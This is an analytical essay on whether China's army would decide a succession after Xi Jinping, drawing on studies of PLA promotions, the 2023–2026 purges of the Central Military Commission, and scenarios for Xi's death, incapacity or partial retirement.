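No successor had been named by early 2025, according to Wuthnow's *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*, and in 2026 the only member left on the Central Military Commission (CMC) besides Xi is a general, Zhang Shengmin. Even a leader who took over in 2027 would lack the years of CMC experience that Li expected. Li's mistake matters because his argument was most convincing for a planned succession. With no heir in place, Xi's sudden death becomes a more important test of that argument.

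His argument about government has a mixed record. In 2021 he cited China's COVID-19 policy as an example of quick learning. In November 2022 protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities, and within weeks the leadership dropped most of its controls. But as he would have predicted, the army did not have to intervene. He also cited the Standing Committee, where more than half the members were not Xi's protégés, as a sign of limits on Xi's power. Three of the four he named (Li Keqiang, Wang Yang and Han Zheng) left the committee in October 2022.

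Good government may prevent mass protests like those of 1989, but a popular, well-run Party could still split over who should lead it, as it did in 1976. Torigian's emphasis on prestige and coercion also suggests that the army would not stay out of such a struggle. An article in War on the Rocks takes a position between Torigian's and Li's. It argues that civilians usually remove Chinese leaders through formal Party deliberation, but that whether they try, and whether they succeed, still depends heavily on senior officers' willingness to support them.

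A claimant without personal networks in the army would find it hard to call out troops, as Li says. But officers with no patron among the claimants would have to rely mostly on their guesses about each other, and those guesses could change very quickly.

### What 12,000 appointments show

Promotions can help show whether Xi really lacks a network in the army. For *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* (2023), Mattingly collected more than 12,000 career postings of 1,295 officers. The officers include everyone who reached the level of deputy military region commander or commissar, or higher, since 1949, though his analysis concentrates on the Hu and Xi years.

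He counted an officer as tied to a CMC vice chairman if the two had served in the same unit or office in the same year, before either joined the commission. Serving in different parts of the same military region did not count. He compared how often officers with and without such ties became full generals or reached an equivalent post.

Under Hu, officers connected to vice chairman Guo Boxiong were more than 25 percentage points more likely than their peers to become full generals, and those connected to vice chairman Xu Caihou were more than 50 points more likely. Officers connected to Xu were also about 50 points less likely to have combat experience, so merit is unlikely to explain their advantage. Ties to Hu himself did not predict promotion.

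The networks also affected whether officers obeyed. When Hu ordered an investigation of Gu Junshan, a corrupt logistics general whom Xu protected, nobody openly refused, but the CMC's inspectors twice failed to act. Hu had to ask the Party's civilian inspectors to step in, and about half a year passed before Gu lost his post in May 2012.

The pattern changed under Xi. Ties to the vice chairmen Xu Qiliang and Zhang Youxia had no measurable effect on promotion, but Mattingly finds that ties to Xi helped. Xi had career ties to four of the CMC's ten members in his first term, and to about half of the members he appointed in each of his next two terms. These ties are hard to reconcile with Li's claim that leaders since Deng have had no networks of their own in the army. Mattingly concludes that the army has become much less likely to support a split in the leadership, but he expects this stability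 to last only while Xi is healthy and does not retire.

The data measure personal ties imperfectly, because two officers who shared an office may have disliked each other, and an officer who bought his promotion may never have served with the seller. Every officer in the data had already reached a high rank, so the data provide little evidence about favouritism lower down. The comparison also shows only a correlation, and the evidence on Xi's own ties comes largely from a few CMC appointments. Xi has since removed both vice chairmen of his third-term commission, although he had known Zhang Youxia for decades and He Weidong had commanded a division in Fujian when Xi governed the province.

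Mattingly's claim that Xi has "largely stamped out" patronage networks now looks too strong. His figures show only that the vice chairmen's former colleagues lost their advantage. A different article in War on the Rocks describes officers who still depend on personal connections for promotion and for protection during investigations.

A related article by Mattingly found that Chinese leaders give more weight to personal ties when choosing generals if they face a threat at home. *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"* (Jetter and Swasito, 2024) reproduced the article's main results, but the findings on domestic threats changed considerably when those threats were defined differently. *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)* (Mattingly, 2024) questioned the quality of the alternative data but accepted that such threats are hard to measure. It is therefore unclear whether a leader who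 feared a challenge would choose loyal generals over experienced ones.

Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, studied civilian politicians' ties to the military, using data on over 117,000 postings of 34,140 officers between 1927 and 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to enter the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Standing Committee, especially if they were outside the leader's own network. Jost and Mattingly suggest that leaders reward these civilians with lower posts but keep them off the Standing Committee, where they could mount a challenge. This supports part of Li's argument, because the politicians best placed to follow Xi will probably have few friends in the army. It also suggests that past leaders saw civilians with military friends as a serious danger.

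### How Xi keeps control, and where it fails

Xi controls officers through more than appointments. Wuthnow describes how Xi broke up four powerful general departments in 2015–16 and created separate offices for political work, discipline, prosecution and auditing. These report directly to the CMC, so Xi can learn about an officer through several channels. He reportedly spends about half a day each week in his CMC office and helps choose commanders down to group army level. Between 2014 and 2016 he dismissed more than 50 serving officers ranked major general or above.

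Xi made resistance difficult to organise. According to Mattingly, he first secured his position among serving officers and then moved against Guo and Xu, who had retired and no longer controlled troops. He targeted people one by one and did not reveal who would be next. In the illustrative model, a general considering resistance faced a high L and had no reason to expect that others would join him. Rotating commanders also made it harder for them to guess their colleagues' intentions.

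But most of the people who monitor the army come from it. Xi did not appoint civilian inspectors or auditors, and investigators later removed the head of the military court and Miao Hua, the admiral who ran the political work department. Rotation was also uneven. About 40% of the senior generals in CMC departments in 2021 had not been posted outside Beijing in the previous decade. Wuthnow thinks most of Xi's ties to officers are superficial, unlike Deng's bonds with men he had fought beside, and an officer can pretend to agree with Xi's political campaigns. Xi's links to the army are stronger than Li thought, but less dependable than one might conclude from Mattingly's data.

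Xi has also used rewards to win officers' cooperation. He mostly kept to the usual rules on promotion and retirement, and left ground force generals in most of the top posts after cutting 300,000 personnel. No high-ranking officer lost his job because units were merged, and those who stayed reportedly received a 40% pay rise. He also let the army keep running its own affairs with little civilian interference. An officer with a secure career has more to lose by joining the wrong side, so he has reason to obey Xi while Xi is in charge and to wait if two people claim to have replaced him.

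Wuthnow expects the next leader to come from the civilian elite and lack a strong following among officers. Such a leader might find it easiest to leave the army considerable autonomy in return for its acceptance of his authority, but the army would then be neither fully obedient nor fully professional. He would make this bargain while officers were still judging whether he would last.

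## Have Xi's purges made the army less able to decide a succession?

Xi has removed most of the generals with whom a new leader could strike such a bargain. Of the six officers the Party named to the CMC alongside him in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains. Most of the dates below come from The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

| CMC member named in 2022 | Position | What happened |
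|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Investigation announced 24 January 2026; the Party expelled him that autumn |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Vanished in March 2025; the Party expelled him on 17 October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Vanished in late August 2023; the Party expelled him on 27 June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Fell with Zhang Youxia, on the same dates |
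| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspension announced in November 2024; the Party expelled him on 17 October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

The campaign began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles. It soon reached defence minister Li Shangfu and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe. Both have since received suspended death sentences for corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

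Zhang Youxia's removal took nine months to complete. China's legislature dismissed him and Liu from the state CMC in late August 2026. On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party and sent their cases to military prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The Central Committee confirmed the decision on 29 October. For the seven months before the legislature acted, Zhang was under investigation but still formally a vice chairman of the state CMC. The title did not protect him while Xi was clearly in charge, and no unit is known to have moved to help him.

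### The Fifth Plenum and the new commanders

The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its Fifth Plenum, a full session held from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 non-voting alternates attended. A year earlier, 168 full members and 147 alternates attended. The 279 people present in 2026 were about 74% of those chosen in 2022, the lowest share since 1978, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*.

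The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, though some reports say 34. Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务* reports that the Central Committee reviewed 34 cases, 18 from the Party's civilian inspectors and 16 from the CMC. In one of the civilian cases, Li Yunze, a former head of the financial regulator, lost his Party posts but not his membership. The summary of World Journal's *5中全會「大清洗」34人 除黨籍數創文革來新高 胡春華露面* counts him among the expelled, although the article itself gives the correct figure. By HK01's count, no plenum since 1978 had confirmed so many expulsions. The Fourth Plenum had confirmed 14 the year before.

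All 16 military men lost their membership. Three had been commanders or commissars of theater commands. Zhang Hongbing had been political commissar of the People's Armed Police, which would probably be the first force to face a crowd in Beijing. Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang had both run the CMC's General Office. Zhong had been Xi's secretary since 2002, and Xi had used him to keep watch on the generals before purging him.

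The plenum also put Zhang Shengmin on the Politburo, which had no officers left after the purges. According to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, Neil Thomas of the Asia Society says nobody had joined the Politburo between Party congresses since 1994. The plenum added no one to the CMC, and on 4 November five of its seven seats were still empty. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military in Singapore, told The Straits Times in September that he did not expect Xi to fill them before the Party congress in late 2027.

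Xi has moved faster at the level below. After promoting Yang Zhibin and Han Shengyan in December 2025, he made two more officers full generals on 3 July 2026, as Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) records. At the plenum, nine officers wore the insignia of theater commands. From this the South China Morning Post inferred a new line-up, which UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* passes on:

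| Theater command | Commander | Political commissar |
|---|---|---|
| Central (includes Beijing) | Han Shengyan | Liang Ping, likely |
| Eastern | Yang Zhibin | Zhang Jichun, perhaps acting |
| Southern | Wang Xiangfeng, likely | Nobody identified |
| Western | Wen Junfei, perhaps acting | Zhang Shaoying, likely |
| Northern | Peng Jingtang, likely | Li Dongyou, likely |

The authorities had not announced the names of any of the seven new men, all of whom rank below full general. Their subordinates may not know whether the seven will keep their jobs.

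### How deep the purge goes

The Party announces only some removals, so the total depends on whether disappearances are also counted. In February 2026 CSIS, a think tank in Washington, published a database of 101 officers who had held posts on the CMC or at the two grades below it. The authorities have officially removed 36 of them since 2022, and the rest have disappeared from public view.

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, compared the database with a directory of about 176 posts at these levels and found that about 52% had lost at least one holder. The losses were heaviest at the grade just below the CMC, which includes the theater commanders, the service chiefs and their commissars. All 25 posts at that grade had lost at least one holder, and together they had lost 38 officers. One grade further down, about 38% of 145 posts had lost at least one holder.

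A missing officer may be ill or retired, so 101 is an upper estimate. The Fifth Plenum confirmed part of that count. Its October communiqué was the first official statement that the Party had expelled Huang Ming of the Northern Theater and Wang Haijiang of the Western Theater. In February, CSIS had found only three theater leaders who were still in place and senior enough to join the CMC, and neither man was among them. The South China Morning Post's count is more cautious, at about 30 generals under investigation since 2023 and nine more missing.

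In February acting commanders led the army, navy, air force, Rocket Force and armed police, and the Joint Staff Department had no director. In August many senior posts still had acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The gaps will take time to close because officers usually spend three to five years at one grade before promotion. Fravel also estimates that the pool of candidates for the top commands has shrunk by more than a third.

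The army has also lost most of its votes on the Central Committee. Of the 44 officers the Party chose for the committee in 2022, up to 37 had been removed or gone missing by February. If the committee had to choose between two claimants, hardly any serving generals would take part.

### The charge against Zhang and Liu

The day after the investigation became public, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, accused the two generals of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined the CMC Chairman Responsibility System" (Bill Bishop's translation, quoted in Tracking People's Daily's *Thinking about What Zhang's Purge Could Mean for China's Leadership Succession*).

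That system gives Xi the last word on everything the commission does, so the accusation could cover almost anything, including refusing an order, promoting friends behind his back or hiding bad news from him. No official statement has named an order that Zhang disobeyed or described a plot. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University, writing in the CSIS report, reads the phrase as a convoluted way of saying that Zhang did not respect Xi's authority over the army. He dismisses the corruption charge as a distraction, arguing that everyone near the top of the PLA has taken bribes, paid them or tolerated them. He also doubts a rumoured charge that Zhang gave nuclear secrets to the CIA, but notes that nobody can object to removing a traitor.

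The September announcement was a little more specific, saying that Zhang and Liu had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken bribes to help others get promoted. A vice chairman who sells promotions is also using a power that the rules reserve for the chairman, so the political and corruption charges may describe the same conduct. By contrast, when He Weidong and Miao Hua were purged in October 2025, the defence ministry spoke of job-related crimes involving very large sums.

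The official accusation against Zhang suggests that Xi wanted other officers to know he counts building a following inside the army as disloyalty to him. It is weak evidence of what Zhang did.

### Why Xi did it

*Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026) argues that Xi mainly wanted to clean up the army so that it would be ready to fight by its centenary in 2027. Wuthnow studied the careers of 43 officers whom a US government report lists as purged between 2023 and December 2025. In June 2024 Xi told senior officers at Yan'an to widen the fight against corruption. Of the 15 officers purged before that speech, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Of the 25 purged afterwards, 21 came from other parts of the army and 16 were operational commanders. The dates for the other three are unclear. It looks as if a procurement scandal led investigators to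 further problems, perhaps including faked training results.

Nearly every general has some responsibility for readiness, so the explanation would fit almost any list of generals. Career records show where an officer worked, but not why Xi dismissed him. The list also ends before Zhang Youxia fell, and Wuthnow concedes that a wish to consolidate power is most relevant to Zhang's case. After He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu were the only remaining CMC members with experience running operations, and Zhang had prestige of his own as the son of a revolutionary general.

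Factional explanations of the purges were popular before Zhang Youxia's fall. *PLA Factions and the Erosion of Xi's Power Over the Military*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief in early 2025, divided the high command into two groups. The "Shaanxi Gang" around Zhang lost many men in the first wave of removals, which hit the equipment department he had once led. The "Fujian Clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua suffered in the second wave, which the article suggested Zhang might be behind. It also cited six PLA Daily commentaries from 2024 that praised collective leadership, mostly by writers from organisations with ties to Zhang's network, and concluded that Xi's hold on the army was weakening.

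Zhang's fall less than a year later makes that conclusion hard to accept. Wuthnow's figures also weaken it. Eighteen of his 43 officers had some career link to He and ten had one to Miao, but most had no link to either man. Only four, including He and Miao, had served in the group army that supposedly produced the clique, and He's political commissar in the Eastern Theater was not purged. The commentaries are still relevant, because Xi could have taken their praise for collective leadership as an attack on the chairman responsibility system. But the Party has preached collective leadership for decades, and China Brief itself warned that such inferences are often speculative.

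Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, focuses more on what the generals lost as a group. Many scholars assume a tacit bargain in which the Party leaves military matters to the army in return for political loyalty. Saunders argues that Xi long claimed the right to decide everything but in practice respected the army's interests, and that the latest purges suggest he no longer does. Wuthnow's evidence limits this claim somewhat. Although individual generals are no longer safe, the army still investigates itself and keeps outsiders from examining its accounts. After Xi, however, a claimant who promised officers autonomy in return for support would be offering something they had just seen a leader take back.

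In the Tracking People's Daily essay, Manoj Kewalramani interprets the purge as preparation for a succession. He expanded the essay in RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026). Zhang was older than Xi, had fought in Vietnam and was almost a peer, so he could have questioned Xi's choice of heir or become a rallying point for people who preferred someone else. Younger generals will not have that standing. Kewalramani argues that any heir will be much weaker than Xi, so Xi has reason to make sure the heir does not face a strong army. Brian Hart of CSIS also thinks succession politics probably played a part.

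Kewalramani presented the essay as thinking aloud, and there is little direct evidence for it. Its argument fits Zhang well but hardly explains why Xi started with missile officers in 2023. Zhang's age counts in its favour, because he was 75 and Xi could have let him retire in 2027. In retirement he might have kept his influence among the generals, as Ye Jianying did after losing the daily running of the CMC. He can't use that influence while disgraced and awaiting trial.

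Both explanations are compatible with the empty CMC seats. For the succession, they differ mainly on whether the army will have established leaders again. If Xi wants readiness, he will eventually appoint capable commanders and leave them in place, and by the early 2030s some will have followings of their own. Wuthnow expects them to be better educated and more confident than the men they replaced. If Xi fears rivals, he will remove anyone who becomes popular, and the army will have no obvious leader for as long as he lives.

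### Nobody to rally behind

The purges make it harder for officers to unite against a successor whom the whole Party accepts. Whoever starts such resistance must be known and trusted in commands other than his own, and most of the remaining generals are new to their posts. They have also watched colleagues disappear for forming cliques, so a general takes a serious risk if he calls another to ask what he thinks of the new leader.

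The same weakness hurts a successor whose claim is in doubt, because he too would need a senior general to tell the commanders that their colleagues were behind him. A reader who replied to Kewalramani's essay similarly argued that men like Zhang linked older networks with younger officers, and that losing them could make a succession more brittle.

The illustrative model of ten commanders can show when each effect is likely to be stronger. Claimant A needed six of the ten, and a commander with W = 1 and L = 4 joined only if he put A's chance of success above 80%. Suppose that when an acting commander joins A, his unit has only an 80% chance of following him, because his subordinates doubt he will keep his post. A then needs six units to follow their commanders.

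| Situation | Chance that each colleague joins A | Chance that a unit follows its commander | A's chance if this commander joins | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respected general vouches for A, and the commanders are well established | 70% | 100% | 90% | Yes |
| The same general vouches for A, but the commanders are acting | 70% | 80% | 59% | No |
| The Party names A, nobody disputes it, and the commanders are acting | 90% | 80% | 89% | Yes |
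| A and B both claim the Party's backing, no general vouches for either, and the commanders are acting | 50% | 80% | 23% | No |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Doubt about whether units will follow lowers A's chance from 90% to 59%, even though his colleagues are just as willing to join. An acting commander may also have more to gain, because A can offer to make his post permanent. With W = 2, the commander's threshold falls to about 67%, which is still above A's 59% chance.

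If the Party is united, acting commanders are enough to carry out its decision. They expect each other to obey, and a rival has no general who could persuade them otherwise. In that case, the purges work as Kewalramani thinks Xi intended. If the Party is divided, nobody can tell the commanders which side the others favor, so most of them wait. The army as a whole becomes less able to choose a leader, but also less able to protect one.

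If commanders waited, whoever had a few armed men in the right building would decide the succession. A claimant who repeated the 1976 arrests of the Gang of Four today would have no one like Ye Jianying to reassure distant commanders. But his opponents would have nobody to organise a response, which would probably help him more than the lack of a figure like Ye would hurt him, since he would already hold the prisoners and the television station.

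Some evidence shows how the army performs with gaps in its command, but none of it comes from a political crisis. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing. In April 2025, after the Eastern Theater had lost its commander, the PLA took 19 days to respond, according to Bonny Lin in the CSIS report. The next big exercise, that December, began 12 days after the event that prompted it and a week after Yang Zhibin was appointed commander. Lin notes that the delays may have been political. On the Indian border, Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises stayed about the same even though six senior officials were removed in 2024 and 2025. So routine work continues under new or missing commanders, but unplanned work may be slower. In both places, however, everyone knew that the orders came from Xi.

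### The one general left

If Xi died with the CMC as it stood in early November 2026, Zhang Shengmin would be its only remaining member. The commission's rules give him no command of his own, but he would be the only general on the Politburo and the obvious person for commanders to call.

Zhang Shengmin has more influence over individual officers than his career suggests. He led the agency that investigated them, so he may know damaging things about many of the officers who survived the purges. He may now also help select and vet the new commanders, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which relays a Japan Times report. Officers have a reason to follow his lead if they owe him their promotion, and a stronger one if they have something to hide. Torigian's account of how Deng's side used damaging information against Hua suggests that such information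 can be very useful in a leadership struggle.

But officers are unlikely to rally behind Zhang Shengmin. He briefly commanded an artillery platoon before moving into political work, where in 2012 he drew up 16 rules on what Party cadres could say. Many of the officers whose help he would need have lost friends or patrons to his investigations. Wuthnow compares him to Kliment Voroshilov, the political officer whom Stalin kept while purging most of his other marshals. Wuthnow also warns that the discipline inspectors could become a vested interest, because they are the only part of the army's system for policing itself that the purges have spared.

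Xi could reduce this dependence by filling the CMC's vacant seats, which requires a Central Committee vote. According to Hart, strong commanders could repair their organisations quickly but might build new followings, while cautious ones would be safer for Xi but less useful to his successor. Until he fills the seats, a successor would have to rely on Zhang Shengmin or deal separately with commanders who may not know each other well.

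## How could a crisis after Xi unfold?

Somebody would have to take over Xi's titles before any commander could follow a successor. Xi has four that matter: general secretary, chairman of the Party's Central Military Commission (CMC), chairman of the state's CMC, and president. Only the presidency, the weakest, passes automatically.

### Who inherits each post

The Party constitution (English text, China Daily, 2023) governs the two Party posts. The state constitution governs the other two posts, and the rules below come from China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018).

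| Post | Automatic successor | Who chooses the next holder | Who calls the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretary | None | The Central Committee, from the members of the Standing Committee | The Politburo calls the Central Committee, but the general secretary calls the Politburo |
| Chairman of the Party's CMC | None | The Central Committee | The same |
| Chairman of the state's CMC | None | The full National People's Congress | The Congress's own standing committee |
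| President | The vice president | Nobody needs to | No meeting needed |

The rules for the Party posts leave a gap if the general secretary dies, because he is the one who calls the Politburo. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* suggests that whoever runs the Secretariat could claim the right to summon the members, since the Party constitution makes the Secretariat the Politburo's working body. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, lists Cai Qi as head of both the Secretariat and the Party's General Office. Cai's duties also cover the Central Guard Bureau. Wang Dongxing had similar control over the guards in 1976, but Cai also sits on the Standing Committee, so he could be a candidate to succeed Xi himself.

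In theory, a very small group could choose a leader under these rules. Asia Society calculates that 13 Politburo members could hold a valid meeting and call a plenum, 103 full members of the Central Committee would be enough to hold it, and 52 of them could carry the vote. The purges may have lowered these numbers. If only the 162 full members who attended the October 2026 plenum counted, 82 would be enough for a meeting and 42 for a decision. But a leader who took office with 42 votes would look very weak, and any claimant would want the vote to appear unanimous.

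Xi's death would leave six people on the Standing Committee, who could split three against three. Under the Party constitution, a Party body that is almost evenly divided on a major question must wait, discuss the matter further and vote again. In an emergency it must follow the majority at once, but this rule does not specify who decides whether there is an emergency.

The Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between plenums, so they could claim the right to name a temporary chairman of the party CMC, much as the Politburo gave Hua Guofeng the chair on the night of the 1976 arrests. Filling vacancies on the state commission would be harder. Only the full National People's Congress can choose its chairman. When the Congress is not in session, its standing committee can fill the commission's other seats, but only with people the chairman has nominated.

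Han Zheng, who has been vice president since March 2023 according to Surf Wiki, would become president. He left the Standing Committee in 2022, so he could not become general secretary unless a plenum first put him back on it. He also could not declare an emergency or a war unless the legislature decided to. Asia Society thinks a president who took office this way could still cause trouble by blocking government business, especially if the legislature's chairman helped him.

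### Four scenarios, five years later

*After Xi* (McGregor and Blanchette, 2021) describes four ways Xi's rule might end, without saying which is most likely. The first was a handover at the 2022 Party Congress, but Xi took a third term instead.

In the second scenario, Xi would retire in 2027 or 2032. McGregor and Blanchette reasoned that an heir for 2027 would almost certainly have to join the Standing Committee in 2022 while under 63. Only Ding Xuexiang, born in 1962, did so, and he has no seat on the CMC. The next Congress is due in the second half of 2027, and the Party constitution allows a delay only in unusual circumstances. Czin thinks Xi will probably stay, and expects the main question at the Congress to be whether he names an heir. If the Party applied its informal rule that leaders aged 68 or over retire, Ding would be the only current member of the Standing Committee young enough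 to remain, but Czin expects Xi to make exceptions for some old allies, as he did in 2022.

An heir named in 2027 could have five years to prepare before Xi finished a fourth term at 79. But Czin also points out that, apart from Xi and his predecessor, every heir apparent in the People's Republic ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised.

The third scenario was a challenge or coup while Xi was still in power. McGregor and Blanchette considered a coup extremely unlikely without a systemic crisis, because plotters could hardly meet or talk without the security services noticing. An open challenge at a Party meeting would be difficult too, since the first person to object could not know whether anyone would join him. The purges have since removed the generals best placed to organise a plot.

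The last scenario was Xi's sudden death or incapacity. Xi was 67 when McGregor and Blanchette wrote, and he is now 73. The Party shows no more sign of a succession plan than it did then, and the purges have nearly emptied the CMC. *China's looming succession crisis*, a shorter Foreign Affairs article by the same two writers, warned that Xi's coalition could splinter into groups with different candidates, and that people he had punished might try to return.

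### If Xi dies before naming an heir

Nobody can know how the days after Xi's death would go, but the rules and the events of 1976 suggest where the army could matter.

In the first hours, probably only Xi's doctors, his bodyguards and Cai Qi, the head of the General Office, would know what had happened. Cai would have to tell the other members of the Standing Committee, but he could tell his allies first. The Central Guard Unit could protect all six remaining members or stop some of them from leaving home. If the guards continued their normal work, the army would be a bystander. If they detained a member on Cai's orders, they would be his instrument. Their commander would be an arbiter only if he could realistically refuse Cai and help the other side.

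The Politburo would then have to meet, probably within a day or two. If the six remaining members of its Standing Committee agreed that Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second after Xi, should preside, nobody would have much reason to ask who had the right to call the meeting. If they disagreed, each side might call its own meeting and dispute the other's. Some Politburo members would also have to travel to Beijing, including the Party chiefs of Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing and Guangdong. The guards control who enters Zhongnanhai, and the Beijing Garrison controls much of the city around it. A garrison commander who chose for himself which members to let through could decide the dispute without arresting anyone.

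The most dangerous stage would be the choice of a CMC chairman. Until the Politburo named one, commanders would have no superior entitled to approve troop movements. Zhang Shengmin could vouch for a candidate but could not give the orders himself. If a united Politburo named one person, commanders would probably obey, and the army would act on the Politburo's behalf. If commanders heard two names, most would probably wait, leaving the guards around the leaders to decide the contest.

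A plenum of the Central Committee would then have to confirm the result. A united Politburo would need soldiers only to keep the capital secure while the members gathered. If the Politburo were divided, its factions might compete for control of the aircraft and roads that members needed to get there. A Chinese general who decided on his own to fly in members to help one claimant, as Zhukov did for Khrushchev, would also be an arbiter.

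Asia Society identified two possible networks among Xi's followers, one from his years in Fujian province and one from Zhejiang. It thought the Fujian group, which included Cai Qi, was better placed to use force, partly because He Weidong and Miao Hua sat on the CMC. Both men have since lost their posts. Cai might still have the guards on his side, but he no longer has He and Miao to reassure commanders farther away.

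A stroke that left Xi alive but unable to speak could be worse than his death. The vice president can act for the president only "when so entrusted by the president", and McGregor and Blanchette found no public procedure for replacing an incapacitated general secretary or CMC chairman. CMC documents need the chairman's signature, so the commission's work would stop unless somebody signed for him. Whoever controlled access to the sickroom could claim to be passing on his wishes. Stalin took nearly five days to die in 1953, and the men around him plotted while they waited. Officers would have even more reason to do nothing than if Xi had died, because he might recover and ask what they had done. The army would most likely be a bystander as long as recovery seemed possible.

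### If Xi keeps the army but gives up the Party

Xi could also retire as general secretary but remain CMC chairman, as Jiang Zemin did in 2002. He would have good reason to keep command of the military. McGregor and Blanchette cite research by Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans, who found that 41% of autocrats suffer exile, imprisonment or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. Asia Society doubts that Xi will give up much, because he seems to prefer the security of formal office to influence in retirement.

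Suppose Xi stepped down as general secretary and the Central Committee elected an heir. The Party constitution requires the general secretary to sit on the Politburo Standing Committee but sets no such condition for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, so Xi could leave every other Party body and still command the army. The army's only role in the handover would be to accept it.

Suppose crowds fill central Beijing a year later. Xi wants to send in the armed police, but the heir wants to talk to the protesters. Xi could give the order himself, because the armed police answer only to the CMC. If they obeyed, Xi would be using them as Deng Xiaoping used the army in 1989, and the heir would be in Zhao Ziyang's position.

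But the heir would have options that Zhao lacked. Xi would have officially stepped aside as Party leader, and the heir, as his successor, could call the Politburo without a legal argument. The Politburo could then use the Central Committee's powers to tell the army to stay out. The Party constitution says that Party organisations in the army must follow the Central Committee's instructions, but Xi could answer that it also gives the CMC a chairman responsibility system, a phrase that appears in the Chinese text in Wenhui Bao (2022). A commander would then have two orders, each with some basis in the rules. The army could most easily become an arbiter at this point, because an officer would have to decide which order was valid.

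The heir's last resort would be to have the Central Committee remove Xi from the CMC. Even if the heir won that vote, Xi would still chair the state commission until the full National People's Congress met and dismissed him. Until then, the heir would depend on the Central Guard Unit to protect him and the people who had voted with him. The unit's loyalty might depend on who ran the General Office, so the heir would be taking a serious risk if he let Xi's man keep that job.

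Xi would probably win such a contest in the first year or two. Nearly every senior officer would owe his post to Xi, and each would expect the others to obey Xi. That advantage would shrink as Xi grew frail and officers began thinking about their careers under the heir. If Xi then died, the country would be in a much better position than in the first case, because it would already have a general secretary who could call Politburo meetings. The Central Committee would still have to choose a new CMC chairman, but it would have an obvious candidate.

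### The case for an orderly succession

The men who would have to fight over the succession depend on the Party staying in power for their careers, their wealth and their families' safety, and an open split in 1989 nearly took all of that away. Asia Society expects a disorderly succession but thinks the end of Party rule is the least likely result. McGregor and Blanchette add that the Party's organisation can limit some of the disruption, since its departments would keep working while the leaders negotiated.

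These leaders can also coordinate easily because the Standing Committee has a public rank order that every official and general knows. If Xi died tonight, they could all guess without conferring that Li Qiang would preside at the next meeting, and each could expect the others to guess the same. Singh's account of coups suggests that such shared expectations are very powerful. Nan Li also expected the rank order to settle who would fill a sudden vacancy. The rules help by limiting the candidates for general secretary to the surviving members of the Standing Committee, unless a plenum adds a member.

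The handovers of 2002 and 2012 support this view, because officers accepted both new leaders without a known conflict over the troops. Neither handover began with a leader's death, but three Soviet general secretaries died in office between 1982 and 1985, and the Soviet Party replaced each within days, without a fight over the army. Brezhnev's colleagues had plenty of time to manoeuvre during his long decline.

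Xi may be planning more than outsiders can see. Asia Society takes seriously an argument by the journalist Chun Han Wong that Xi's vision for China may not survive without a smooth succession, which gives him a strong reason to prepare one. Xi could write his choice into Party documents and make the other leaders endorse it. Mao settled on Hua only five months before he died.

This case is convincing for the first week, when only an unusually bold politician would challenge the rank order, but less so for the years that follow. Xi had five years as heir apparent before he took over in 2012, and Hu was alive to support him. Li Qiang has had no such preparation, and many officials would see him as a caretaker. Hua also came first in rank after Mao, and Deng still displaced him. A quiet funeral and a unanimous vote would therefore be poor evidence that the succession was over.

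### What happened after the coup rumours

Rumours that Xi had lost power have spread outside China twice in recent years. In late September 2022, he was not seen in public for days after returning from a summit in Uzbekistan, and social media users claimed that the army had put him under house arrest. They pointed to cancelled flights and a video of a military convoy. Xi appeared on state television on 27 September, visiting an exhibition in Beijing, and a month later the Party gave him a third term.

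More elaborate rumours spread in summer 2025. In one version, Hu Jintao, former premier Wen Jiabao and two other retired leaders had joined forces to unseat Xi, and his resignation was certain. Others described Zhang Youxia as the most plausible challenger and said Cai Qi was moving closer to him. Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked such claims against Xi's public activities that July in *Terminal Authority*, an assessment for the Jamestown Foundation. Xi was still chairing meetings and receiving foreign leaders, and his presence in the central media had not declined. The four supposed plotters were all over 80 and had no visible control over the army or the police.

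Ajirotutu and colleagues concluded that Xi was still dominant, though they no longer ruled out a gradual fragmentation of the leadership. Their main judgement has held up well. Six months later Zhang, rather than Xi, fell from power. In October 2026 Xi presented the Politburo's work report to a plenum, and the plenum's communiqué, published by Xinhua, still called him the core of the Central Committee.

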